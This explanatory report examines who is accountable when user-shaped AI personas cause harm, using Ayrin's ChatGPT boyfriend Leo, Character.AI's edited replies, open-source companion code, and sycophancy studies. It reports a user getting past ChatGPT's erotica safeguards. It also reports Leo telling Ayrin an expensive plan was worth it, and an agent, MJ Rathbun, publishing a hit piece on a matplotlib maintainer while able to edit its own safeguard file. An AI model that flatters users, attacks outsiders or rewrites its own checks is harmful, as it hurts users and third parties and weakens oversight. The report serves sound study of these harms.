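# Accountability for AI Personas Shaped by Users Through Memory and Instructions

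## What a user-shaped persona is made of

A chatbot's persona is the stable manner, role and apparent values that it shows to a particular user. Companies offer some personas ready-made. Users make others by giving a general-purpose chatbot standing instructions and then talking to it for weeks or months while the product stores notes. The company that trained the model, the company that runs the product and the user each supply part of such a persona. Accountability is the problem of deciding what each of the three is responsible for if the persona harms someone.

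"Leo" is an unusually well-documented persona. *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025) reports on a nursing student who goes by Ayrin online. She opened a ChatGPT account in the summer of 2024, after watching Instagram videos that showed how to make the chatbot flirt. She typed four sentences (26 words) into the personalization settings. They began "Respond to me as my boyfriend. Be dominant, possessive and protective," and then asked for a balance of sweet and naughty, with emojis.

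The rest of the persona came from both Ayrin and ChatGPT. ChatGPT supplied the name Leo, which is Ayrin's star sign. About a week in, she brought up a fantasy in which her partner sees other women, and the model made up two women and a hike on which Leo kissed one of them, a blonde called Amanda. Ayrin felt jealous even though the women were fictional. When she later wrote that these stories hurt, the replies called the fetish unhealthy and proposed that she and Leo be exclusive, and she agreed. She also learned which prompts would produce sexually explicit text, which OpenAI had trained the model to avoid, and she ignored the orange warnings on her screen. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Hill that the company had instructed the chatbot to avoid erotic behavior but that users could subvert the safeguards.

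It is a mild case. Hill reports no injury or lawsuit, and some of Ayrin's friends thought Leo was good for her. The case is useful because Ayrin shared so much of what she typed and of Leo's replies that the parts of the persona are easy to tell apart.

### The six parts

A language model writes a reply by continuing a text that the product gives it. The product reassembles that text each time the user sends a message, typically in this order: system prompt, custom instructions, memory, interaction history, new message. The reply also depends on the model's trained weights. Products differ in the details, and the table describes ChatGPT.

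| Part | Who writes it | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | OpenAI, through training | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| System prompt | OpenAI | OpenAI, and usually not the user | OpenAI |
| Custom instructions | The user | The user and OpenAI | The user, at any time |
| Memory | The user and the product | OpenAI; the user sees saved items or a summary | The user can correct or delete items; the product keeps updating them |
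| Interaction history | The user and the model, by turns | The user sees the chat, but may not know how much of it the model still reads | The user can delete chats; the product cuts long ones |
| New message | The user | The user and OpenAI | The user, before sending |

Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the developer adjusts during training. They determine how the model continues the text it reads, but they are not part of that text. In Leo's case, they account for the fluent romantic prose and the initial reluctance over erotica. They probably account for some of the flattery too, since Hill notes that training on human ratings tends to make chatbots sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot is inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

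The system prompt is text that the company running the product places before every conversation. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, that users may not know these prompts exist. OpenAI has also promised never to use them in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, but users largely have to trust that it keeps this promise. A persona can also include a preset personality, such as Friendly or Cynical, which OpenAI writes and the user picks from a menu. A saved memory or an instruction in the chat can override the preset's visible traits, but the safety rules are the same for every preset.

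Custom instructions are the part of a persona that most clearly belongs to the user. They apply immediately to every chat, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limit as 1,500 characters on the cheaper plans and 5,000 on the others. Ayrin's instructions were only 26 words long, which would take up about a tenth of the smaller limit, yet she spent up to 56 hours in a single week with the persona they shaped.

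Memory consists of records that the product keeps between conversations and feeds back to the model. Some are things the user asked the product to remember, and others are things it inferred. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can correct or delete these records, though deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

Interaction history is the stretch of past messages that the model can still read, and the model wrote about half of them. Once a reply had mentioned Amanda, she was part of the text that the model continued in every later reply in that conversation. Ayrin had asked for other women in general, but the model made up the hair color and the hike.

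OpenAI also ranks the parts. Under its chain of command, the model should follow the Model Spec's root rules first, then system messages from OpenAI, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages. The model's own earlier replies carry no authority as instructions, though it still reads them. OpenAI announced a revision in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The revision does add guidance on memory. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

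OpenAI trains its models to follow the ranking, but the training does not always succeed. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. For example, users are near the bottom of the ranking, but Ayrin got past a higher-ranked rule in her explicit chats.

### What memory does and does not alter

An AI system's memory of a user is usually text added to the model's context, and the model's weights don't change. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes a background process that draws on many past chats and supplies the result as context to later ones. A stranger who could send the same model exactly the text that Ayrin's account sent would get something very like Leo.

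Ayrin's own experience suggests the same. In 2024 a conversation could run for about a week before it filled the context window, the text the model could process at once, then around 30,000 words. After that she had to start again. The next Leo kept the broad outline of the relationship but lost the details. Amanda became a brunette, and Leo was chaste until Ayrin coaxed the model into being explicit again. By January 2025 she was on Version 20. If her instructions and the underlying model stayed the same across a reset, the explicitness must have depended heavily on the lost history. This is one user's account, not a controlled comparison, and a model can respond differently to the same text, but the pattern is what one would expect if the persona is stored largely in the text the model is given.

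A change made by OpenAI had a different effect. The Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times follow-up, includes Ayrin's complaint that Leo became more sycophantic in January 2025. She had valued Leo partly because the replies sometimes corrected her. The Times had found that OpenAI altered the chatbot early that year to bring users back daily, which made it overly agreeable. Ayrin had not asked for this, and she could not easily tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model or rewritten the hidden text. She drifted away and canceled her subscription in June.

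A user's words can reach the weights by two routes. The first is OpenAI's own training. The company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user switches that setting off. It then decides what to train on, and the resulting model goes to other users too. The second is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected examples. A company or a technically able user can fine-tune a model toward a particular persona, and that persona will remain even after every memory is deleted. For an ordinary ChatGPT account, neither route explains how Leo remembered Ayrin from one day to the next.

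### Developer, deployer and user

In this report, the developer is the company that trains the underlying model, the deployer is the company or person that puts the model into service for others, and the user is the person who talks to it. Other documents use different terms. In OpenAI's Model Spec, a "developer" is a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models, which this report calls a deployer. Some laws and companies call the deployer an "operator".

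OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. It trained the model behind Leo, wrote the system prompt, built the memory feature and sent the orange warnings, so it cannot blame a supplier. However, outsiders can build custom versions of ChatGPT for other people to use, and they then do some of the deployer's work.

When a companion app is built on another firm's model, the developer and the deployer are different companies. The deployer rents access to the model, writes the character into the system prompt and may run its own memory system. The developer may add system messages that the deployer cannot see. The deployer can also send the model "assistant" messages that the model never generated, so even what look like the persona's own past words may be the deployer's. If Ayrin had met Leo in such an app, the same 26 words might have been in the system prompt, where she could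 not see them. The model would have received nearly the same text and behaved in nearly the same way, but someone other than Ayrin would have written those words.

In the third arrangement, a user runs his own agent, a model connected to tools such as email or a web browser so that it can act as well as talk. He writes the system prompt and the memory files himself, and there is no separate deployer between him and the developer. The Model Spec covers this case, mentioning customers who "act as both developers and end users themselves". If he has downloaded a model whose weights are public, he can also retrain it, and the developer has no practical way to update his copy. The people he might harm are often outsiders who never agreed to deal with a chatbot.

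### Personality and personalization

*Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), an issue brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, distinguishes personality from personalization, two trends that public debate tends to merge. It defines personality as a system's human-like traits and behaviors, such as friendliness, humor or skepticism, and personalization as the features that adapt a system to one user's preferences, behavior, history or context.

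An AI persona can have a distinct character without using much information about its user, and the reverse is also possible. For example, "Monday", a custom version of ChatGPT, is moody with everyone and needs no information about the person typing. Meta's assistant can remember that a user is vegan and avoid suggesting omelettes, which requires almost no character.

Berrick and Gray distinguish personalization from personality because the risks and the law differ. Personalization means collecting intimate data and drawing inferences from it, so it falls mainly under privacy and data protection law. Personality carries risks such as emotional dependency and delusion, and many of the early injury claims against chatbot companies depend on it. They also argue that each increases the other's risks. A system that recalls personal details can give the false impression that it understands and cares,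 and a warm manner encourages people to disclose more.

The distinction is useful for sorting harms but less useful for assigning authorship, because a persona like Leo combines the two. "Possessive" is a personality trait, and Leo had it because one particular user asked for it. Berrick and Gray allow for this, noting that traits may come from a developer's design or from a user's stated preferences. User-shaped personas normally combine the two in this way.

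### Four questions in the word "responsible"

Disputes about personas make little progress partly because "responsible" can mean four things: who caused the behavior, who is to blame for it, who must pay for the damage, and who must prevent a repeat. The answers can differ widely, as one of Leo's replies shows.

Although Ayrin and her husband were living apart to save money, she subscribed in December 2024 to ChatGPT's new $200-a-month plan, hoping that it would let her current Leo go on indefinitely. Each version lasted only a couple of weeks longer. She paid again in January, did not tell her husband how much she was spending, and wrote to ChatGPT that her bank account hated her. OpenAI sells the plan and trained the model, which replied in Leo's voice that if the plan made her life better and "more connected to me", it was "worth the hit to your wallet".

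That answer plausibly came from the model's trained tendency to agree, Ayrin's instructions calling for a possessive boyfriend, and the affectionate conversation that preceded it. If one of them had been missing, the answer might have been more sober. Which one mattered most is a factual question that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

Blame also depends on what each party knew and could control. Ayrin knew that she was evading the rule on erotica, but that rule has nothing to do with advice about money. OpenAI encourages customization, and its *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) tells users that the chatbot can take on a "personality" and adapts to their guidance. In the companies' defense, Giada Pistilli, the principal ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Hill that moderators cannot anticipate every scenario. She added that companies want to keep users engaged because engagement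 brings in revenue.

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), which discusses Ayrin and Leo, the philosophers Voinea, Register and colleagues assess blame by comparing chatbots with novels and video games. A novelist fixes every fact of the story. Game developers set the rules within which players act, and can patch a game after release. Users and chatbots invent the story together, so a chatbot company has less control over the content than a game developer. But the company chooses the chatbot's initial personality, can impose limits and updates later, and can monitor what users do. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms even though they cannot perfectly control the output. This argument seems to show that a company can bear some of the blame, but it leaves open how much remains for a user who wrote part of the story.

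Whether someone must pay is a legal question, and the answer can differ from whether they are to blame. Some product liability rules make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof that it was careless. But an adult who chose to buy a subscription would probably struggle to recover the price, even if the reply that encouraged her deserves blame.

The duty to prevent a repeat may fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Ayrin could have deleted her 26 words in under a minute, but that would have changed only her own Leo. OpenAI could change how the model responds to money worries for every user at once.

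These questions call for different evidence, so it makes sense to examine a real case in stages. An investigator can first establish who wrote each part of the text, then measure what each part changed. The investigator can then consider what each party could foresee and prevent, followed by the terms the user and the deployer accepted, and then the law. The final step is to decide who has to act next.

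## Establishing who wrote what

The best evidence about a harmful reply is the exact text the model received just before writing it. An investigator who has that text can identify who wrote each part. The text rarely survives intact, because several parties hold the records behind it and those records keep changing. The table lists what to preserve when a company runs the chatbot.

| Record | Who has it | What is lost if only a screenshot survives |
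|---|---|---|
| System prompt in force that day | The deployer | What the company told the model to do |
| Custom instructions in force that day | The user has the current text; only the deployer might have earlier versions | Whether the user asked for the behavior |
| Memory entries, with dates | The deployer; the user sees saved items or a summary | What the model had in front of it about the user |
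| Edited messages, before and after | The deployer | Whether the model or the user wrote the words |
| Model version | The developer and the deployer | Which weights produced the reply |
| Full log | The deployer; the user can usually export a copy | What led up to the reply, including warnings and refusals |

A screenshot is often the first evidence to appear, and it can exaggerate either the chatbot's role or the user's. A screenshot of Leo's reply about Ayrin's bank account would show a chatbot encouraging a woman to overspend, but not that she had asked for a possessive boyfriend. A screenshot of her 26 words would make her look like the only author.

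Users can do better with little effort. ChatGPT lets them export their conversations, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such copies, which give each message's time, an identifier and the model used. A user should export before deleting anything, and should copy the custom instructions and memory page separately on the same day. The deployer has to supply the system prompt and any record of changes to the product, such as the change that made Leo more sycophantic.

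When a user runs his own agent, the instructions, memory files and logs are on his machine, and the company that supplies the model has at most a record of the requests he sent. An outsider harmed by the agent may have only what it posted in public.

### Memories that nobody asked for

Dash and colleagues studied who decides what ChatGPT remembers. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, donated their ChatGPT histories. At the time, these histories recorded a call to an internal tool named "bio" whenever ChatGPT saved something. The researchers matched each call to the user message just before it, which gave them 2,050 memories from 65 of the users. They checked those messages for words such as "remember," "store" and "forget," and found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%.

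*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger study of a very different group, got almost the same result. Direct commands accounted for 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The study allowed for misspellings and for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. Both studies would miss requests that were worded unusually or made several messages earlier, but these seem unlikely to change the overall result.

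OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. It also told users on its help page that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembers. Zaman and Hoque consider this claim misleading. When they tried ChatGPT, the "memory updated" notice did not always appear.

A user who didn't ask for a memory may still have supplied its content. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories are grounded in what users wrote, but they measure grounding as the share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's messages or in earlier memories. The figure drops to 47% when a memory is compared only with the message that triggered it. Because the wider comparison includes earlier memories, a new memory can also count as grounded when it repeats something the product wrote before.

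Their second test is more informative. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some memories were rated low because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded, but others contained claims that ChatGPT had added. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana," which the user had not said.

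That addition is harmless, but the same process also affects health information. Zaman and Hoque found temporary complaints saved as lasting conditions. In one example, which they altered to protect the user's identity, a question about symptoms became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". A persona that later treated the user as chronically ill because of such a note would be relying on a symptom that the user reported but the product recorded as lasting.

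Both studies cover the older system, in which most memories could be traced to a particular message. OpenAI began replacing it in June 2026. The new process works from many chats at once, so a memory may have no single triggering message. It also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went. This makes the product more useful, but an investigator who looks in August may find a memory that has changed since the harm occurred. The user can save a copy of the visible summary, but only OpenAI could keep the full memory state for each date.

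### Replies that the user rewrote

Even a complete log can mislead about who wrote a reply. Character.AI, an app on which people create and talk to characters, has let users edit a character's replies. This became important after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 and his mother sued the company. He had spent months in a romantic and sexual relationship with one of its chatbots. In CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, says an internal investigation confirmed that Setzer rewrote a number of replies to make them explicit. He says the most sexually graphic replies "were instead written by the user".

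If that is right, the model did not write some of the worst text in the log. But an edit also affects later replies, because the model continues from the edited text. If a user edits one reply to make it explicit and the next is explicit without editing, the model wrote the second, but the user's words helped produce it. The company also contributed by building the edit button and offering it to minors. According to OODA Loop's *Character AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*, editing let users add content that the bot might not otherwise have produced. The company withdrew the option for minors in December 2024.

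Ruoti's statement is limited evidence because it is a defendant's description of logs that the defendant holds, and it gives no count of the edited replies. It is also about explicit content. Setzer's mother told CBS News that in her son's final messages, the bot asked him to "come home", and nothing in Ruoti's quoted remarks suggests that Setzer wrote that line.

A good record would keep the model's original reply, the edited version and the time of the change. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), an NPR report on a later case brought by two Texas families, notes that Character.AI labels edited replies "edited," and that the families' lawyers say none of the logs they cite had been edited. The label can show whether anyone changed a reply but not how much of the original remains, and it is easy to crop out of a screenshot.

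### What the code settles before anyone types

Companies seldom let outsiders inspect how an AI companion stores memories or decides to send a message. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, therefore studied open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They chose twelve of 93 eligible projects: four companions, four assistants built on similar mechanisms, one system meant for both purposes, and three add-on components. They recorded how each one handled memory, identity, unprompted contact, background activity and actions outside the chat, and whether each rule was in executable code or in an instruction to the model. Because they did not run the programs, the results describe what the software is set up to do.

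The projects differ in what they record as fact about the user. GAIA, an assistant, instructs its model to treat the user's own statements as evidence and to exclude the assistant's claims, so that guesses are not stored as facts. Miru, a companion, stores the model's impressions of the user, including emotional triggers and growing familiarity, which the user never confirms and which may be wrong. Companions stored such impressions more often than assistants did, with exceptions such as N.E.K.O, which keeps only conversations in which the user took part and records the user's corrections. Users cannot see any of this in the chat, where a familiar-sounding reply could rest on something they said or on something the model concluded.

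The code also shows which stored text could have influenced a reply. One companion component, dylan-heartbeat, can write diary entries about times when it sent the user nothing. Feng and colleagues found no code that feeds those entries back to the model, so even an alarming entry would probably not explain anything the persona said later. Another companion component, pulse, does feed its notes back. Its timer wakes the model while the user is away, and it saves a short record even if the model chooses to rest. The persona can then mention that rest in conversation as something it did.

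Outdated or deleted material may also survive. GAIA and pulse keep outdated facts alongside the current ones, and the assistant Leon permanently erases deleted records only after a retention period. This is awkward for a user who wanted something forgotten, but it can help an investigator.

Whether a limit holds depends largely on whether code or a prompt enforces it. For example, an unwanted message that arrives while the user is away would look much the same on the phone in the three systems below, but the likely cause differs. In the assistant Sentient, code holds notifications during quiet hours, so a message that gets through then suggests a gap in the developer's checks. GAIA's prompt tells a background run that started by mistake to stop without notifying the user, but no code enforces this, so a stray notification suggests that the model didn't follow an instruction. The dylan-heartbeat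 program sends whatever the model writes unless the model outputs a specific marker for doing nothing, so an unwanted message may be the software working as its author designed it.

Systems also handle a user's refusal in very different ways. If a user turns down a mini-game in N.E.K.O, the code waits longer before sending the next invitation. Leon uses a model to judge whether the user's answer was a refusal, and then makes similar suggestions less often. GAIA only instructs its model not to repeat offers that the user has declined. Miru's model interprets the user's responses to earlier messages and writes its account into the records that describe the relationship, where a refusal can keep affecting how the persona treats that person. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows the user this record.

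For the second half of the study, the researchers interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience when they began. They generally understood how the agents worked but still felt that their agent made choices of its own. One participant, P10, had once mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her agent looked up the school's website, which moved her. She said the wake-up was programmed but looking up the school was "something he decided at that moment".

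This is partly right, since she had not told the agent to look up the school. But each part of what happened has an identifiable source. She set the timer, connected the web tool and made the remark, and a model that someone else had trained picked the school from the many things it could have looked up. Feng and colleagues warn that when developers, users and the model produce an outcome together, people may come to see it as the agent's own decision. They recommend that systems show which behaviors code enforces, which a prompt only requests, and which are defaults, so that people can trace responsibility to specific choices.

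Authorship is harder to establish for another participant, P3, who deleted much of her system prompt at her agent's "strong suggestion" after it had complained that the prompt was too controlling. A file history would correctly record the change as hers, but it wouldn't show that the idea came at least partly from the model, so an investigator would also need the conversation.

The limits participants set also affect what evidence exists later. P10 connected an email tool partly so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. P1 restricted her agent to read-only access only after it had modified files on her computer. Feng and colleagues accept that a user may not want to read everything an agent writes, but they argue that records about the user and actions that affect people outside the relationship should stay open to inspection. The interviews are a small sample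 from one social media platform, and nobody checked the women's accounts against their systems. The code findings may not carry over to commercial products either. Still, what happened to Scott Shambaugh makes the argument for keeping actions that affect outsiders open to inspection look strong.

### The MJ Rathbun agent

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run an agent on their own machine. OpenClaw was one of the assistants that Feng and colleagues later examined.

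The public timeline is fairly clear. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh charted the agent's GitHub activity and found that it ran continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening, February 10, to Friday morning. During that time, the agent opened a pull request with a small performance improvement to matplotlib, for an issue labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the pull request. Eight hours into the 59-hour stretch, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post, which Shambaugh quotes, accused him of rejecting the code because an AI had written it and speculated that he felt threatened. The agent then linked to the post under the closed pull request and later published an apology. According to the Longterm Wiki, the story was at the top of Hacker News by February 12.

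The person running the agent kept it going for six days after the attack and then came forward anonymously. They called the project a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs, manage its own reminders, and blog often so that they could follow its work without getting messages. Their replies to it were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a GitHub comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

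The user denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. They said that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional". But they also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", between two sentences that deny involvement. They almost certainly left out a "not", but the error is unfortunate because this statement is the main piece of testimony.

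They also released SOUL.md, the plain-English file that defined the agent's persona. The agent read this file at the start of each session and could rewrite it. Its instructions were to have strong opinions, to call things out, and not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak (text designed to defeat a model's safety training). At least three authors may have contributed to the file.

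| Passage in SOUL.md | Clue to its author | Likeliest author |
|---|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | A spelling mistake typical of a person | The user |
| "Always support the USA 1st ammendment" | Another such mistake, but the user doesn't know when the "Champion Free Speech" line appeared or changed | Probably the user |
| "Don't stand down", with advice not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you" | The user doesn't know when this appeared or changed | Unclear |
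| The invitation to revise the file | OpenClaw's default file contains instructions to self-modify | OpenClaw's developers |
| Many of the more polished lines | They resemble AI writing | The agent, the default file, or text the user pasted in |

The "Don't stand down" passage matters most because it comes closest to describing what the agent did. In the copy that Shambaugh reproduces, it is the only passage with curly apostrophes. He had noticed that the user's statement also had curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had straight ones, and took this as a sign that the user had written the statement in a word processor. This suggests that the user wrote the passage too, but the evidence is weak because many programs insert curly apostrophes automatically.

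SOUL.md included a safeguard requiring the agent to tell the user whenever it changed the file. Feng and colleagues found similar limits written into prompts in other systems, but here the agent could edit the file that contained the limit. The user is unsure when two of the lines appeared. The agent may have failed to report an edit, the user may have forgotten one, or the user may be playing down their own part.

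Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the user ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no autonomous agent. For the first possibility, he cites the steady activity day and night, the speed of the research and writing, the factual errors, and the apology, which a troll would have had little reason to post. If the agent did act without direction, the user may have written its combative file, or the agent may have made the file combative through its own edits. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

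His estimate seems reasonable, but the activity data don't distinguish well between his first two possibilities. The user could have sent an order at any point in the 59 hours, and an agent working around the clock could have carried it out. The agent had published its own copy of SOUL.md, which matches the user's except that the last several lines are missing. But the user controlled the agent and could post to its blog, so the copy isn't independent confirmation. The agent's own statements are even weaker evidence. In one comment it referred to guidance from its operator and also claimed to have deployed itself. A model answers questions about its past from whatever text it has, which may not record what happened.

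No one has proved who the user is, who wrote the decisive lines, or whether anyone approved the post. The model behind the post is also unknown. The user said they had switched between models from several providers to keep any one company from seeing everything the agent was doing, so no one company can supply the full log. The transcript of the hours before the post would show whether the user sent an order, and dated versions of SOUL.md would show when each line appeared. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the file's history before the user came forward, but the user gave him only one version.

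## Measuring what memory and instructions changed

Knowing who wrote a line does not show whether it changed the agent's behavior. Even if a file history proved that MJ Rathbun's user wrote "Don't stand down", the agent might have attacked Shambaugh without it. An investigator can investigate this with a replay test, which runs the same message again with one part of the context removed to see what changes.

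### Running the message again

Leo told Ayrin that the $200 plan was worth the expense. An investigator who had the full text the model received before that reply would first send it unchanged to the same model many times and count how often the model encouraged the spending. The investigator would then run three otherwise identical batches, one without Ayrin's 26 words of custom instructions, one without the memory, and one without both. Whoever scores the replies should not know which batch they came from.

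The test needs many runs because a model's word choice is partly random. An investigator who reran a message once and got a harmless answer would learn very little. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions alongside stored memories and ran each question three times. With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, irrelevant memories distorted the answer to 32% of the questions on a single run, and to 59% of them at least once in three runs.

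The model may also have changed since the harm occurred. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, related to their chatbot use. For each user message, the researchers gave a model the transcript up to that point, collected a new reply, and had another model judge whether the reply showed behaviors such as endorsing a delusion. About 64% of the original replies came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they reran GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies showed delusion-related behaviors, compared with 86.2% of the originals.

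Part of that gap comes from selection, because the researchers had picked these conversations for their bad replies, and a second reply from the same model would tend to be better. But they also lacked the original system prompts and memories, and the users may have had a different version of GPT-4o. A company accused of harm could run a similar test, get a mild reply and offer it as evidence that its product was safe. This would be weak evidence unless the company had restored the model's full original input.

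The hardest problem is that the user's messages also depend on the instructions. Deleting Ayrin's instructions from the last exchange would leave in place the rest of an affectionate conversation that they helped produce. The model might well still sound like Leo, and the test would then understate the effect of the 26 words. The investigator could restart from the first message instead, but Ayrin would have written different things to a blander chatbot, and nobody knows what. Moore and colleagues never fed a new reply back into the conversation, so their results cover single replies, not how a whole conversation would have gone.

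Deleting memories can also remove more than the investigator intended, because the model receives them inside text the deployer wrote, such as a heading. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten people's conversations with an AI companion over up to 120 days. When the researchers labeled the same earlier messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when the reply needed nothing from it. Deleting a whole memory block removes both the user's information and the deployer's label, so the investigator needs to test the label separately.

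Shortening the history is also risky, because a replay that keeps only the last few pages could omit an earlier message that matters. In a random sample, only 3.4% of messages depended on something outside the current thread, but when one did, the message it depended on was typically more than 2,000 messages back.

### Changing the model or the length of the conversation

An investigator cannot test the effect of the trained weights by deleting them, because the model cannot reply without them, but can give the same text to a different model. Moore and colleagues did this with models from several companies. On the same transcripts, delusion-related behaviors appeared in 15.6% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 64.1% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the same words from a user can be much more dangerous in one product than in another. Larger and newer models were not consistently better.

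The length of the conversation also mattered. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. One possible explanation is that a model copies bad replies from earlier in the conversation. Even after they adjusted for this, another 100 messages added about four points to delusion-related behavior.

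### What memory does to advice

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-eight students at American colleges used the study's chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten.

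The models answered with no context, with a student's actual conversations as context, or with a short memory profile distilled from those conversations. A judge model counted a reply as "agreement sycophancy" if it did not suggest that the writer had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
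| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper reports these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the writer about 30% of the time without a memory profile and about 75% of the time with one. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not show this increase.

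For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. The user did not write this instruction, and Jain and colleagues suggest that it may matter more than the information about the user.

Even when the researchers filled the context with machine-generated conversations that contained nothing about the student, Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 15 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9 and GPT 4.1 Mini's by 5. The Llama figure is uncertain because the model produced gibberish with 55% of these contexts, which the researchers excluded. A careful replay test should therefore include a batch that replaces the deleted part with neutral text of the same length. Otherwise testers may attribute to the user's words an effect that any text would have had.

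Jain and colleagues also measured "perspective sycophancy", in which a model mirrors the user's viewpoint. The students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics, written by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, matched their own views. Giving the models a student's conversations did not significantly change the match on average. The match became closer only when the model could work out the student's politics, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. It seems that a model must know a person's opinions to mirror them, although it can flatter someone it knows little about.

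The study could not test the memory features of ChatGPT or other commercial chatbots, because the companies do not let outside programs use them. All its participants were students, and two weeks is short compared with the months some people spend with a persona.

The model's role matters too. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on five datasets. They attached invented user profiles to the prompts and had a judge model compare each reply with one written without a profile. If the profiles made no difference, the judge would favor each kind of reply about half the time.

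On requests for personal advice, the judge found the personalized reply more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8% of pairs. The models used what they knew about the user to question the premise, but with more emotional validation and hedging. In debates, where the user agreed or disagreed with a position the model had taken, the personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalization makes models firmer when they give advice but less firm when they act as social peers.

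The finding about peers needs some qualification, because a model that is more open in one reply won't necessarily give in. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with a single model, Qwen3 235B. The profile made it abandon its position significantly more often only when the opponent also argued from personal experience.

Kelley and Riedl also used Reddit dilemmas, and the profiles did not change how the models assigned responsibility. Jain and colleagues found large changes on the same kind of question. The comparison is rough because the two teams mostly tested different models. But Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl gave no instructions for using the profile, which again suggests that the deployer's wording partly determines how much a profile changes the answers.

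### Two alarming figures

Pulipaka and colleagues report a median failure rate of 53% for "cross-domain leakage", in which a memory from one area of life distorts an answer about another, and 97% for memory-induced sycophancy. They used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, kept those that also made other models fail, and had people check that they were realistic. Because the cases were selected this way, these rates don't estimate how often memory spoils an ordinary answer.

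The definition of failure is also strict. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence from memory, and a question counted as failed if any of its three answers scored 3 or higher. The median of the single-run failure rates that the paper lists for each model is 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy.

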